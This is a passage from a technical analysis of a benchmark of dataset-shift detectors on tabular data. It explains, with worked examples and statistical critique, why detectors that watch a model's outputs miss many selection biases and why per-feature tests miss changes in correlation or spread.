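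The black-box detectors did worse than the per-feature tests on all four. The hard version had detection rates of only 0.00, 0.04 and 0.02 on three of them, below the 5% false-alarm rate expected from the test when there is no shift. The soft version did better on under-sampling and over-sampling but missed about half of the cases that the per-feature tests always caught.

The averages also hide large differences between datasets. The per-feature test's rate of 0.71 on feature-by-feature subsampling has a standard deviation of 0.45 across datasets, which is close to the maximum possible for rates between 0 and 1 with that mean. The test must therefore have flagged the bias nearly every time on about 15 datasets and almost never on the other six. For joint subsampling, PCA's mean rate is 0.38, with a standard deviation of 0.39. With 21 datasets, the margin of error on that mean is about ±0.17,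 so PCA's lead over the per-feature test (0.20) is less certain than the averages suggest.

The detectors that use the original features caught Gaussian noise easily, and the soft black-box detector caught it fairly easily. PCA, the best detector for joint subsampling, caught small Gaussian noise only 24% of the time. The other detectors' high rates may be partly due to noise creating values that never occur in real data. In a column where 90% of the rows are exactly zero, such as capital gains in census records, adding even a tiny amount of noise to every row pushes about half of those zeros below zero. The KS statistic is then at least 0.45, far above any threshold for 1,000 rows. Selection bias doesn't help detectors in this way, because every remaining row is real.

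Knock-out was about as hard to detect as joint subsampling. The soft black-box detector scored highest, at 0.23, and the domain classifier scored 0.00. This is partly because the simulation changes the data so little. In Adult, the census dataset, removing a quarter of the majority class raises the minority share from 24% to 30%. Even with all the labels known, a test on 1,000 source and 1,000 target rows would detect that change only about four times in five. In the credit card data, removing 40% of the majority class raises the share of fraud from 0.17% to 0.28%, or from about two rows in 1,000 to about three, which is too small a change for any detector to find in a sample of this size.

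No detector caught the only-one shift more than 60% of the time, even though it is an extreme label shift in which every target row belongs to one minority class. This is probably because too few rows were left after the shift. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt applied each shift to 2,000 target rows. Only three or four of those would be fraud in the credit card data, and about 80 would remain in the Santander customer data, where the minority share is 4%. The target samples in such cases can't have had the "1,000 rows" given at the head of the table.

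More generally, the shifts are hard to compare because they may differ in strength. Under-sampling drops half of the rows by a strict rule. The published description of joint subsampling includes no adjustable strength, and Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt do not report how many rows it removes. Joint subsampling may be hard to detect because of the kind of selection it involves or because it is mild, and the detection rates alone are not enough to tell which.

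### How many rows each detector needed

A detection rate at one sample size doesn't show how many rows a detector needs to find a shift, so Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt gave each detector an efficiency score. A detector gets 5 points if it finds the shift with 10 rows, 4 with 100, 3 with 500, 2 with 1,000, 1 with 2,000 and 0 if it never does. For each dataset and shift type, they ranked the six detectors by this score, with 1 as the best rank, and then averaged the ranks over the datasets.

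| Average rank | Hard black-box | Soft black-box | Domain classifier | Per-feature | Random projection | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint subsampling | 3.98 | 3.98 | 3.98 | 3.26 | 3.29 | 2.52 |
| Feature-by-feature subsampling | 4.86 | 4.12 | 3.24 | 2.69 | 3.00 | 3.10 |
| Under-sampling | 5.55 | 4.81 | 2.74 | 2.43 | 3.50 | 1.98 |
| Over-sampling | 5.69 | 4.90 | 2.48 | 2.26 | 3.52 | 2.14 |
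| Knock-out | 3.02 | 2.71 | 4.24 | 3.74 | 3.62 | 3.67 |
| All ten shifts | 4.63 | 3.54 | 2.96 | 2.63 | 3.65 | 3.58 |

The per-feature test, the simplest of the six detectors, has the best overall rank. Three detectors tie on joint subsampling, each with a rank of 3.98. Detectors that miss the shift at every sample size all score 0 and tie for last, so the identical ranks suggest that these three usually missed it even with 2,000 rows.

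To check whether such gaps could be due to chance, Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt used two standard tests for comparing methods over many datasets. The Friedman test asks whether the detectors differ at all. For every shift type it found that they do. The Nemenyi test then asks which pairs differ. It treats two detectors as different if their average ranks are further apart than a critical distance, which at the 5% level is

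q · √(k(k+1)/(6N)),

where k is the number of detectors, N is the number of datasets and q is a constant, 2.85 for six detectors. With 21 datasets, the critical distance is 1.65.

By this standard, the evidence is firm for under-sampling and over-sampling, where PCA, the per-feature test and the domain classifier beat both black-box detectors by more than 2 ranks. Random projection beats only the hard version.

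For feature-by-feature subsampling, Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt also conclude that feature-based detectors are significantly better than black-box ones. Their ranks support this only against the hard version of the black-box detector, and even there the domain classifier's lead of 1.62 is just short of the critical distance. The soft version trails the per-feature test by 1.43, which is not significant either.

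On joint subsampling, no pair of detectors differs significantly, since the largest gap is only 1.46. The Friedman test indicates that some difference exists, and PCA is the obvious candidate, but 21 datasets are too few for the pairwise test to confirm it. They are also too few to confirm the black-box detectors' advantage on knock-out, where the soft version leads the domain classifier by 1.53.

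### The biased side of the comparison

In Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt's benchmark, the source data represent the population and the target data are the biased sample. People who worry about selection bias usually have the opposite situation in mind. *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (2008), for example, defines the problem as a biased training sample. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt's own introduction also describes rows that are less likely to enter the source data, as in web surveys.

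Some detectors work about equally well whichever sample is biased. For example, a per-feature KS test would do about as well if the source data were biased instead, because swapping the two samples doesn't change the KS statistic.

We can be less sure that the results for PCA and the black-box detectors carry over. The benchmark uses 1,000 unbiased rows to compute the PCA weights and train the model. If those rows had gone through the same selection, PCA would choose its components from a narrower sample and might discard directions in which the population varies a lot. A model trained on biased rows would also make different predictions, especially for the kinds of people who were rare in its training data. The benchmark does not test whether monitoring those predictions would work better or worse.

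The benchmark's setup does match a real situation, such as a company training a model on customers from the whole country and then using it only in branches that attract an unusual clientele. It is a poor match for a bank that trains on the applicants it approved, or a hospital that trains on the patients who reached it.

### How false alarms entered the results

Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt also report an "accuracy" for each detector, which counts correct answers on shifted and unshifted data together. Each dataset contributes ten shift types and only one case without a shift, so a detector that never raised an alarm would score 1/11, or 0.09. One that always raised an alarm would score 10/11, or 0.91, higher than any detector in the study. The best base detector, the per-feature test, reached 0.69 with 1,000 rows and 0.75 with 2,000. This accuracy mostly measures the detection rate, so a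 high score is not evidence that false alarms were rare. With 10 rows, all six base detectors scored between 0.10 and 0.13, little more than the 0.09 for a detector that never raised an alarm.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured false alarms on Adult, one of the 21 datasets. The experiment simulated 30 days of monitoring without any shift, with a fresh batch of rows each day, and repeated this five times for each batch size from 50 to 500 rows. On average, KS tests raised a false alarm on at most 0.4 of the 30 days (1.3%). A domain classifier based on logistic regression, with a fixed threshold instead of a p-value, raised one on 3 of the 30 days with 50 rows per batch and on almost none with 250 or more.

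These figures suggest that false alarms did not inflate the KS results much, at least on Adult, but they need some caution because Singh lists identical counts with and without the Bonferroni correction at every batch size. With 14 features each tested at the 5% level and no correction, about half of the days should have produced a false alarm if the features were independent. The "uncorrected" tests probably already included a correction.

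The way the benchmark combined its five runs also complicates its results. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt write that they averaged a detector's p-values over the runs and counted a detection if the average fell below the significance level. This rule is very strict. If there is no shift, a well-behaved p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the average of five independent ones falls below 0.05 about once in 120,000 times. A single high p-value can also make the benchmark miss a shift that the other four runs detected. If four runs give 0.001 and the fifth gives 0.30, the average is 0.061 and the shift counts as missed.

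The published detection rates don't fit this rule. Joint subsampling has only one setting, so with 21 datasets and one verdict per dataset, every rate would be a multiple of 1/21, such as 0.05, 0.10 or 0.19. But the table contains 0.04 and 0.20, which could be 4/105 and 21/105 if the rates count the 105 individual runs. Most likely the detection rates count single runs, and the averaging applies to other results, perhaps the efficiency scores.

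This difference changes what the soft black-box detector's 0.04 on joint subsampling means. If the figure counts single runs, a 5% test would raise at least as many alarms with no shift, so the detector did not detect anything. If it came from averaged p-values, false alarms would be practically impossible, and the 0.04 would represent real detections. The first reading fits the numbers better.

On that reading, the detectors also had unequal false-alarm rates. The domain classifier scored 0.00 on knock-out over 210 runs, where a test with a true false-alarm rate of 5% would have raised about ten alarms by chance. The soft detector was also stricter than intended. On datasets with two classes, Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt could raise its threshold from 0.025 to 0.089 on average and still keep false alarms at 5%. Some of the misses in the table therefore come from detectors that were set too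 strictly. A fairer comparison would first set every detector to the same measured false-alarm rate.

### Rows that never existed

The perfect scores on over-sampling are weak evidence about selection bias, because interpolated rows can be easy to recognize. Interpolation creates a new row at a point between two existing ones. The benchmark encodes categories as columns of zeros and ones, so a married person has a 1 in the "married" column and a 0 in the "single" column. A row halfway between a married person and a single person has 0.5 in both. If the interpolation was done after this encoding, a domain classifier can identify the new rows by their fractions alone. Interpolation can also produce fractions in columns of whole numbers, such as the number of children.

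Interpolation also moves rows toward the middle of the data, because a point between two rows is never more extreme than both. This shift might resemble some real selection processes, but the benchmark provides no way to separate its effect on detection from the effect of impossible values. Under-sampling does not have this problem, since it only removes rows. Three of the detectors detected under-sampling at a rate of 1.00, which is better evidence that they can catch a strong selection bias.

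### The missing kernel tests

Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt left out MMD and other tests that compare whole rows because Rabanser and colleagues had found such tests no better than per-feature tests with a correction. That study used small images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. On the images' original features, with 1,000 target samples, the two approaches detected 54% and 55% of the shifts. But the simulated shifts were noise, rotations, adversarial changes and the removal of classes. Because the study used images and none of its shifts selected rows by their features, it offers no evidence on whether kernel tests would catch joint subsampling in a table.

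Later work on tabular data suggests that the choice of detector matters. When Singh gradually shifted the ages in the Adult dataset by up to 20 years, the KS test raised an alarm on up to 90% of the days after the change began, while MMD with default settings caught almost nothing.

Pullu and colleagues found the reverse on the Trendyol data. Their kernel test flagged 80.4% of the strong simulated shifts with a false-alarm rate of 3.2%, while the per-feature KS test flagged everything, shifted or not. The KS test failed because the table included columns that work like identification numbers, which differed between the source and target samples even without a shift. Their tests also had access to a synthetic label, unlike the detectors in the 2021 benchmark.

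In simulations by Tan and colleagues, different distance measures worked best for different changes. They recommend KS tests or MMD if the feature means may have moved, and found the Kullback-Leibler divergence better for a change in how the features vary together. The three studies show that the image results were a poor reason not to test whether MMD would beat PCA on joint subsampling, but they don't show that it would, because none of them simulates selection bias.

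### Two figures for the same detector

The benchmark reports two different detection rates for the soft black-box detector on feature-by-feature subsampling with 1,000 rows. The rate is 0.42 in the main results but 0.10 in a separate experiment in which Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt deliberately degraded the model. The 0.10 is for the model before it was degraded, so the two tests should be the same. The two experiments agree to within 0.08 on the other nine shift types, and both give 0.04 for joint subsampling.

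The 0.42 does not seem to be a misprint. The soft detector's ten detection rates in the main results add up to 4.85. Adding one correct answer for the case without a shift gives an accuracy of 5.85/11, or 0.53, close to the published 0.54. If the 0.42 should have been 0.10, the accuracy would be 0.50. The same calculation matches the published accuracy of the other five detectors to within about 0.01.

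The two experiments probably simulated this bias differently, or drew very different random samples. In the same row of the results, a domain classifier that received the model's predictions as well as the features detected the bias only 17% of the time, compared with 70% for one that received only the features. Extra columns can make a classifier somewhat worse, but a drop that large is hard to explain. The soft detector's rate on feature-by-feature subsampling is therefore uncertain, so conclusions about black-box detectors should rest on under-sampling and joint subsampling.

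### Attempts to repeat or extend the benchmark

Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt presented the benchmark at the European Conference on Machine Learning in 2021. Five years later, nobody appears to have published a replication, although the code and the results for each dataset are public. Pullu and colleagues replicated part of an earlier image benchmark by Rabanser and colleagues, and their detection rates differed from the originals by 0.03 to 0.05 on average.

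Other studies address different questions. *Open-Source Drift Detection Tools in Action* (2024) compares three software packages that companies use for monitoring, and criticizes earlier benchmarks for neglecting real-world data. *Performance Prediction Under Dataset Shift* (2022), a follow-up to the main benchmark by the same team at Dataiku, uses ten tabular datasets to study how well a model's loss of performance after a shift can be predicted, but does not rerun the detection tests. Predictors built on shift-detection measures did not generalize well to new kinds of shift.

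Dataiku's blog post is the closest thing to a second trial, but it covers only one dataset, on electricity prices, which is also among the 21. It compares a domain classifier with a black-box detector on 28 simulated shifts, using up to 10,000 rows. The domain classifier again needed fewer rows to detect under-sampling and over-sampling. The black-box detector missed some of these shifts, as well as some of the label shifts it is meant to catch. Dataiku attributes these misses to the small effect both kinds of shift had on the model's accuracy for this dataset.

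## Why do detectors that watch the model's outputs miss selection bias?

An output-based detector can find a selection bias only if the bias changes how often the model makes each prediction. Many selection biases barely change these frequencies, and some don't change them at all. Joint subsampling is probably an example, since black-box detection almost never flagged it in the main tabular benchmark.

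### The data-processing inequality

Applying the same function to every row of two datasets can't make their distributions more different. This is called the data-processing inequality. For example, total variation distance is the largest gap between two datasets in the share of rows that meet any one condition. If 50% of source rows and 75% of target rows describe people over 40, and no other condition gives a bigger gap, the distance is 0.25. A model computes its score from the features, so any condition on the score, such as exceeding 0.5, is also a condition on the features. The distance between the source and target scores therefore can't exceed the distance between their features.

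By the same argument, predicted classes show at most as much of a shift as predicted probabilities, which show at most as much as the features. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) conclude in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* that a detector cannot guarantee to catch every covariate shift if it uses a summary from which the rows can't be reconstructed, because different distributions can produce the same summary.

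*What Changed?* (2026) measures shift in a way that makes the loss explicit. Let Z record whether a row comes from the source or the target data. The mutual information I(Z; X,Y) measures how much a row's features and label reveal about Z, and it is zero when there is no shift. It splits into two parts:

I(Z; X,Y) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y|X).

The first part is the change in the features. The second is the change in P(y|x), which only labels can reveal. Because the score f(X) is a function of the features, the same rule splits the first part again:

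I(Z; X) = I(Z; f(X)) + I(Z; X|f(X)).

An output-based detector has access only to I(Z; f(X)). It can't see any change among rows that have the same score.

For selection bias, this leads to an exact condition. Applied to scores, the selection formula becomes

P(score=t|s=1) = P(score=t) · P(s=1|score=t) / P(s=1).

The distribution of scores stays the same exactly when the average chance of inclusion is the same at every score. Rows that share a score can still have very different chances of inclusion. The hard version, which compares predicted classes, misses selection bias under a weaker condition, that the average chance of inclusion is the same for each predicted class.

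The inequality applies to whole distributions, so it limits what an output-based detector can ever find but doesn't determine which detector will do better on a finite sample from a particular shift. With 1,000 rows, a test on a few outputs can beat a test on hundreds of features because it has fewer comparisons to correct for. In the image study by Rabanser and colleagues, tests on the model's soft predictions detected 70% of the simulated shifts with 1,000 target samples, while per-feature tests on the raw pixels detected 54%.

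### Selection on a feature the model ignores

Suppose a loan model does not use the applicant's region, and region is independent of every feature the model does use. Half the applicants live in the north and half in the south. A sample keeps northern applicants with probability 0.9 and southern ones with probability 0.3, so the northern share rises from 50% to 75%. A test on the region column would find this easily. But at every score, half of the applicants are northern, so the average chance of inclusion is 0.6. The distribution of predictions therefore stays the same, and neither version of black-box detection can detect the shift, however many rows it has.

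Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues show the effect on synthetic data in *Explanation Shift* (2023). They trained a model on three features, only two of which affected the label, then added 1 to the third feature in the target data. With 50,000 rows in each sample, a KS test found the change in the third feature but no change in the predictions. Adding 1 to a column isn't selection, but a detector that watches the predictions misses it for the same reason.

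Complete independence is rare in real tables, and without it some of the change shows up in the predictions. If the model gives a positive prediction to 60% of northern applicants and 40% of southern ones, the same selection raises the northern share by 25 percentage points but the predicted-positive share by only 5, from 50% to 55%. With 1,000 rows in each sample, the hard version would detect this about six times in ten.

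The best measurements of how often output-based detectors miss selection bias come from medical imaging. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) created shifts by changing which images they drew, without altering them, so all their shifts are forms of selection. When they changed the proportion of women in sets of chest X-rays, a detector based on the outputs of a pneumonia model flagged fewer than 5% of the shifts, no better than its expected false-alarm rate. When they changed the mix of scanners in a set of 250 mammography exams, the output-based detector flagged 25% of the shifts. Kernel tests on image features flagged at least 80%, except when the features came from a network with random weights.

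When Roschewitz and colleagues changed how common the disease was, the order reversed, and the output-based detector beat every feature-based one. These rates won't carry over to tables, where the features are columns rather than pixels, but the pattern matches the inequality's prediction that selection on something the model needs for its task shows up in the outputs, while selection on anything else mostly doesn't.

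### Selection that is symmetric about the decision boundary

Selection can also depend directly on the score and still leave the predicted classes unchanged. Suppose a model gives only four scores, all equally common, and predicts the positive class above 0.5. A selection process favours the borderline cases:

| Score | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the population | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
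| Chance of inclusion | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Share of the sample | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.125 |

The predicted-positive share is 50% both before and after selection. The hard version therefore sees nothing, however many rows it has.

The soft version can detect the change with enough rows. In the population, 25% of rows score 0.1 or less, compared with 12.5% in the sample, so the KS gap is 0.125. With the Bonferroni correction for two classes, the critical value is about 0.066 for samples of 1,000 rows and about 0.21 for samples of 100. The detector would usually raise an alarm with 1,000 rows and usually miss the bias with 100. The critical value falls to 0.125 at about 280 rows.

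Some monitors track only a single number for each prediction, such as the probability of the predicted class, as a measure of confidence. That would help in this example, because the share of rows with a confidence of only 0.6 rises from 50% to 75%, a change large enough to detect even with 100 rows. But confidence doesn't record which class the model predicted, so monitoring it can miss other kinds of selection. If selection instead kept the scores 0.6 and 0.9 with probability 0.9 and the scores 0.1 and 0.4 with probability 0.3, the predicted-positive share would rise to 75% while the distribution of confidence stayed the same. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of monitoring methods, warns more generally that drift may not show up in a single summary score.

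Joint subsampling probably works in much the same way. It thins out the rows far from the mean in every direction. If the features are normally distributed and a linear model's decision boundary passes through the mean, this removes predicted positives and predicted negatives in equal proportion, so the hard version can't detect it. The scores bunch together, but a KS test is insensitive to a change in spread. If the scores stay roughly normal and their standard deviation shrinks by 10%, the KS gap is below 0.03. The standard deviation has to shrink by about a quarter before the gap reaches 0.066.

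An off-centre boundary doesn't help the detector much. If the model predicts the positive class for 24% of the population, a 10% shrinkage lowers this to about 22%, which is too small a change to detect reliably with 1,000 rows. This probably explains the benchmark's result, but it isn't proven, because the benchmark's models were random forests rather than linear models, and Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt don't report how far joint subsampling narrowed the data.

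### Changes that cancel out

In the third blind spot, selection greatly changes the class proportions, but it also changes which members of a class enter the sample, and the two effects cancel. For example, a specialist clinic might receive its patients from family doctors, who treat typical cases themselves, refer most of the puzzling ones and refer few healthy people. In the general population, a model that flags illness flags 80% of ill people (a recall of 0.80) and 20% of healthy people (a false-positive rate of 0.20).

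| Group | In the population | Chance of referral | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, flagged by the model | 400 | 0.33 | 132 |
| Ill, missed by the model | 100 | 0.78 | 78 |
| Healthy, flagged by the model | 100 | 0.18 | 18 |
| Healthy, not flagged | 400 | 0.18 | 72 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 300 |

At the clinic, 70% of the people are ill, up from 50%, but the model still flags 50% of people (150 of 300). The higher illness rate alone would have raised that share, but the ill people at the clinic are harder to recognize, and the resulting drop in recall, from 0.80 to about 0.63, offset the increase.

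The guarantee that Lipton and colleagues proved for label shift doesn't apply here. The confusion matrix is invertible, but P(x|y) has changed: the cases the model misses were 20% of the ill in the population and are 37% of the ill at the clinic. When the false-positive rate stays fixed, the full equation for two classes is

change in predicted share = (old recall − false-positive rate) × change in true share + change in recall × new true share.

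The first term is 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.12, and the second is −0.171 × 0.7, or about −0.12. Under label shift, recall can't change, so only the first term remains. An analyst who assumed label shift at the clinic and estimated the share of ill people from the predictions would get 50% and conclude that nothing had changed.

An exact cancellation would be a coincidence, but a detector with limited rows will also miss an approximate one. With 1,000 rows in each sample, the hard version detects a shift only if the predicted share moves by at least about 4.4 percentage points. In the clinic example, any recall between about 0.57 and 0.69 would keep the change below that threshold. So a bias can go unnoticed even if Rabanser and colleagues are right that shifts rarely disappear completely in a detector's summary.

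The soft version might still catch the bias at the clinic. Among the people the model doesn't flag, the share who are ill rises from 20% to 52%. This changes the distribution of scores a lot if the missed cases tend to score 0.4 and healthy people 0.1, but if both groups score alike, the soft version misses the bias too.

Both versions can miss selection bias when changes in different features cancel out in the model's output, even if P(y|x) stays the same. Suppose a credit model adds up two independent yes-or-no features, high income and high savings, each true for half the applicants. Applicants with high income and low savings enter the sample with probability 0.9, those with low income and high savings with probability 0.3, and everyone else with probability 0.6. The average chance of inclusion is 0.6 at each of the three possible scores, so the distribution of scores stays exactly the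 same. But the share with high income rises from 50% to 62.5%, and the share with high savings falls from 50% to 37.5%. Per-feature tests would usually detect both changes with 1,000 rows.

Mougan and colleagues give a similar example in which two features swap ranges. One moves from 0–1 to 1–2 and the other from 1–2 to 0–1, so their sum keeps the same distribution. Selection couldn't produce this shift, because the source data contain no rows with the swapped values.

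### Does a better model help?

A more accurate model makes black-box detection more sensitive to label shift. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt prove that some label shifts become harder to detect as the model gets worse.

The proof uses the confusion matrix C, which converts true class shares into predicted ones. If the true shares change along the eigenvector of C with the smallest eigenvalue, λ, the predicted shares change by only λ times as much. As random labels replace more of the model's predictions, λ approaches zero, and so does the change the detector measures, even though the true shift is as large as before.

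With two classes, λ is the recall minus the false-positive rate. Every label shift lies along the same eigenvector, because one class can grow only if the other shrinks by the same amount. Replacing a fraction p of the predictions with coin flips multiplies λ by 1 − p. For example, if a model has a recall of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.20, a pure label shift that raises the positive share from 50% to 70% raises the share it predicts as positive by 12 percentage points. If coin flips replace half the predictions, that share rises by only 6 points, and the detector needs about 530 rows per sample instead of 130 for the change to reach the alarm threshold.

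Lipton and colleagues had seen the same effect on images of handwritten digits. A network detected a shortage of one digit much less reliably after one pass through the training data than after five. They suggest choosing the model whose confusion matrix has the largest minimum singular value, which can be estimated from labelled source data.

To test the effect on tabular data, Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt corrupted their models' predictions with a probability p between 0 and 0.5 and reran the soft version on all 21 datasets. The table gives some of the detection rates at 1,000 rows, with the models' average accuracy at each value of p.

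| Simulated shift | p = 0.5 (accuracy 40%) | p = 0.3 (52%) | p = 0.1 (75%) | Intact (87%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium Gaussian noise | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Adversarial, Boundary | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Over-sampling | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Under-sampling | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Knock-out | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Joint subsampling | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

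For most shifts, the detection rate falls as the model gets worse. But the detector misses joint subsampling even with the intact model, so a poor model can't be the main reason. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt conclude that black-box detection handles some kinds of selection bias badly, whatever the quality of the model.

The 0.13 for joint subsampling at p = 0.3 is probably not a real improvement. At that level, all the hard-to-detect shifts have rates between 0.13 and 0.17, which suggests that the detector was raising more false alarms. The corruption also seems to have been stronger than described. Changing a tenth of the predictions can lower accuracy by at most 10 percentage points, but the reported accuracy fell by 12. The individual numbers are less reliable than the general trend, which is clear.

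A better model probably wouldn't fix the problem either. A perfect model's predicted classes would be the true labels, so the hard version would directly test whether P(y) had changed. This is ideal for detecting label shift, but it would miss any selection that left the class proportions alone, however much it changed the features. Joint subsampling selects on the features and affects the class proportions only indirectly.

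### The case for watching outputs

Defenders of output-based detectors can reply that the blind spots are partly an advantage. A table may have hundreds of columns that have little to do with the model's task, and a feature-based detector will raise an alarm when any of them changes enough. In Mougan and colleagues' three-feature example, the test on the third feature correctly detected a change in the data, but the change affected neither the label nor the model's performance. Ginsberg and colleagues add that developers often build models to be insensitive to certain changes, so a detector that doesn't use the model will flag shifts that the model can handle.

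Output-based detectors often catch covariate shift too, although nobody has proved that they work for it. In the image study by Rabanser and colleagues, the soft version was the best method overall, even though many of the shifts broke the label-shift assumption. Arnal, Hensel and colleagues (2024) explain in *MAGDiff* that a typical change in the inputs will also change the distribution of almost anything computed from them, but they caution that this second change may be too small to detect.

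Arnal and colleagues also measured how much information can be lost in the last steps of a neural network. They compared the soft version of the output-based detector with a detector that uses the network's internal activity, testing both on images altered by noise, blur and geometric distortions. With 1,000 samples, the output-based detector caught 59% of the shifts on average and the internal one caught 80%. The difference was largest for blur. With 100 samples of handwritten digits, half of them strongly blurred, the output-based detector raised an alarm 5% of the time and the internal one 92%. None of these shifts came from sample selection, but losing information before the output would also affect the detection of selection bias.

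The main weakness of the reply is that accuracy also depends on the labels, so it can change even when the predictions don't. At the specialist clinic, the model flags the same share of people as before, but its accuracy has fallen from 80% to 68%. In the example with four scores, if the scores are correct probabilities, accuracy falls from 75% to 67.5% even though the predicted classes stay the same.

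The reply also fails when the ignored feature affects the label, as income might in the heart disease illustration by Liu and colleagues. Selection on income then changes the model's error rate, but the predictions may not change at all, because income is not one of the model's inputs.

Fraud detection is harder still, because criminals have a reason to make their transactions look ordinary. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) tested a combination of label-free indicators on about 590,000 card transactions with simulated drift. The combination detected every covariate shift and every mixed shift, but it missed the changes in P(y|x) that did not affect the features. Adding more tests on the features would not have helped.

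## Why do tests on the features miss some selection biases?

Tests on the features avoid the information loss of output-based detectors, but they can still miss a selection bias because they are blind to it or weak against it. A test is blind if selection doesn't change the summary it compares. Its detection rate then stays at or below its false-alarm rate however many rows it gets, so detecting the bias requires a different test. A test is weak if selection changes the summary only slightly, in which case enough rows will reveal the change.

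### Relations between features

Per-feature tests are blind to changes in how features relate to each other. The earlier example kept only the rows in which two independent yes-or-no features matched, but a milder selection shows the same blindness. Suppose it keeps matching pairs with probability 0.9 and mismatched pairs with probability 0.3:

| | Both yes | Both no | Only the first yes | Only the second yes |
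|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the population | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Chance of inclusion | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Share of the sample | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

Each feature is still "yes" in half the rows, but the correlation between the features has risen from 0 to 0.5. A similar change could happen when an organisation merges two databases and drops most of the records on which they disagree.

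A feature keeps its distribution when the average chance of inclusion is the same at each of its values, and the same is true of a model's scores. Here that average is always 0.6, so each feature keeps its distribution. An output-based detector might still catch the bias. If the label is positive for 80% of matching rows and 20% of the others, a good model predicts "positive" for matching rows, and the selection raises its share of positive predictions from 50% to 75%.

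Per-feature tests miss a selection bias completely only when there is some symmetry. If each feature were "yes" in only 30% of the population, the same selection would lower that share to 22%, and per-feature tests with 1,000 rows would usually detect the change. Real selection will more often change the correlations a lot and the individual features a little.

Experiments confirm that extra rows don't help per-feature tests detect a change only in the correlation between features. Tan and colleagues simulated 100 normally distributed features, independent in the source data, and ran each setting 100 times. The table gives the share of runs in which per-feature KS tests with a Bonferroni correction missed the change.

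| Change in the target data | 5,000 target rows | 87,900 target rows |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of every feature up 5% | 88% | 0% |
| Variance of every feature up 10% | 53% | 0% |
| Correlation of 0.05 between all pairs | 95% | 91% |
| Correlation of 0.08 between all pairs | 95% | 99% |

The KS tests were weak at detecting the change in variance and could not detect the change in correlation, where they raised alarms about as often as a 5% false-alarm rate would produce. A detector based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares whole rows, missed the correlation of 0.05 in only 5% of runs with 10,000 target rows. The published formula for these simulations gives the target features a mean of 1 instead of 0. This must be a misprint, because KS tests would have detected a shift that large every time.

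Tests on separate columns can also miss a change in how two columns are related when one of them is the label. Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, built a simulator from a survey on mental health in the technology industry and changed how strongly one column depended on another. KS tests on the separate columns did not detect the change. Pullu and colleagues gave their detectors the label as an extra column on public test streams. Per-feature tests still missed every change in two of the five groups of streams, while kernel and projection tests detected them all.

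One remedy is to also test the correlation of every pair of features, but the number of tests grows quickly. Twenty features form 190 pairs, and 100 features form 4,950. With 1,000 rows per sample and uncorrelated features in the source data, a test of a single pair raises an alarm when the correlation changes by about 0.09. After a Bonferroni correction for the number of pairs, the change must reach 0.16 with 20 features and 0.20 with 100. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) adds that testing many covariances together can produce false alarms.

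Pairwise tests also miss some selection biases. For example, if three independent yes-or-no features are each "yes" half the time, and the sample includes only rows with an even number of yeses, then any two features determine the third. But the distribution of each feature and each pair of features is unchanged.

### Changes of spread

Joint subsampling is mainly a problem of weakness, because it makes the features less spread out while their averages barely move.

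The KS test is as insensitive to such a change in a feature as in a model's scores. If a normally distributed feature's standard deviation shrinks from 1 to 0.9, the cumulative distribution stays the same at the mean, falls a little to the left of it and rises a little to the right. The largest gap, about one standard deviation from the mean, is only 0.025. Moving the mean by 0.064 standard deviations would produce the same gap. The alarm threshold for one feature is 0.061 with 1,000 rows per sample, and it falls to 0.025 only when each sample has about 5,700 rows. With a Bonferroni correction for 20 features, each sample needs about 10,000 rows.

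A test that compares variances would detect the same shrinkage about nine times in ten with only 1,000 rows, or about six times in ten after the correction for 20 features. The data therefore contain evidence of the shrinkage, but the KS test is less sensitive to it. The standard variance test, however, assumes normally distributed features. It can raise many false alarms on a column such as income, where a few huge values dominate the variance, so a permutation test or a more robust measure of spread is safer.

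Joint subsampling is harder still to detect when it acts on many features, because each feature changes less. One such rule keeps a row with probability exp(−c·r²/2), where r is the row's distance from the mean and c sets the strength. If the d features are independent and normal with variance 1, multiplying their density by this probability gives another normal distribution, and each feature's variance falls to 1/(1+c). The share of rows kept is (1+c)^(−d/2). The table shows the effect when c is set so that selection always removes half the rows.

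| Number of features | Standard deviation after selection | KS gap per feature | Rows per sample for the gap to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.161 | 140 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.083 | 640 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.034 | 4,700 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.008 | 95,000 |

With 20 features, discarding half the population shrinks each feature's standard deviation by only 3%. The row counts are somewhat too high for the larger tables, because each feature can cross the threshold by chance, but the trend is steep enough that it would remain after correcting for this. A company that monitors each column separately could lose half its population this way and see almost no change.

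### A possible reason for PCA's lead

Real features are usually correlated, which may explain why PCA was the best detector of joint subsampling in the benchmark. The rule above reduces the variance along a direction from λ to λ/(1+cλ). Variance therefore shrinks by a larger fraction in high-variance directions, which are the ones PCA keeps.

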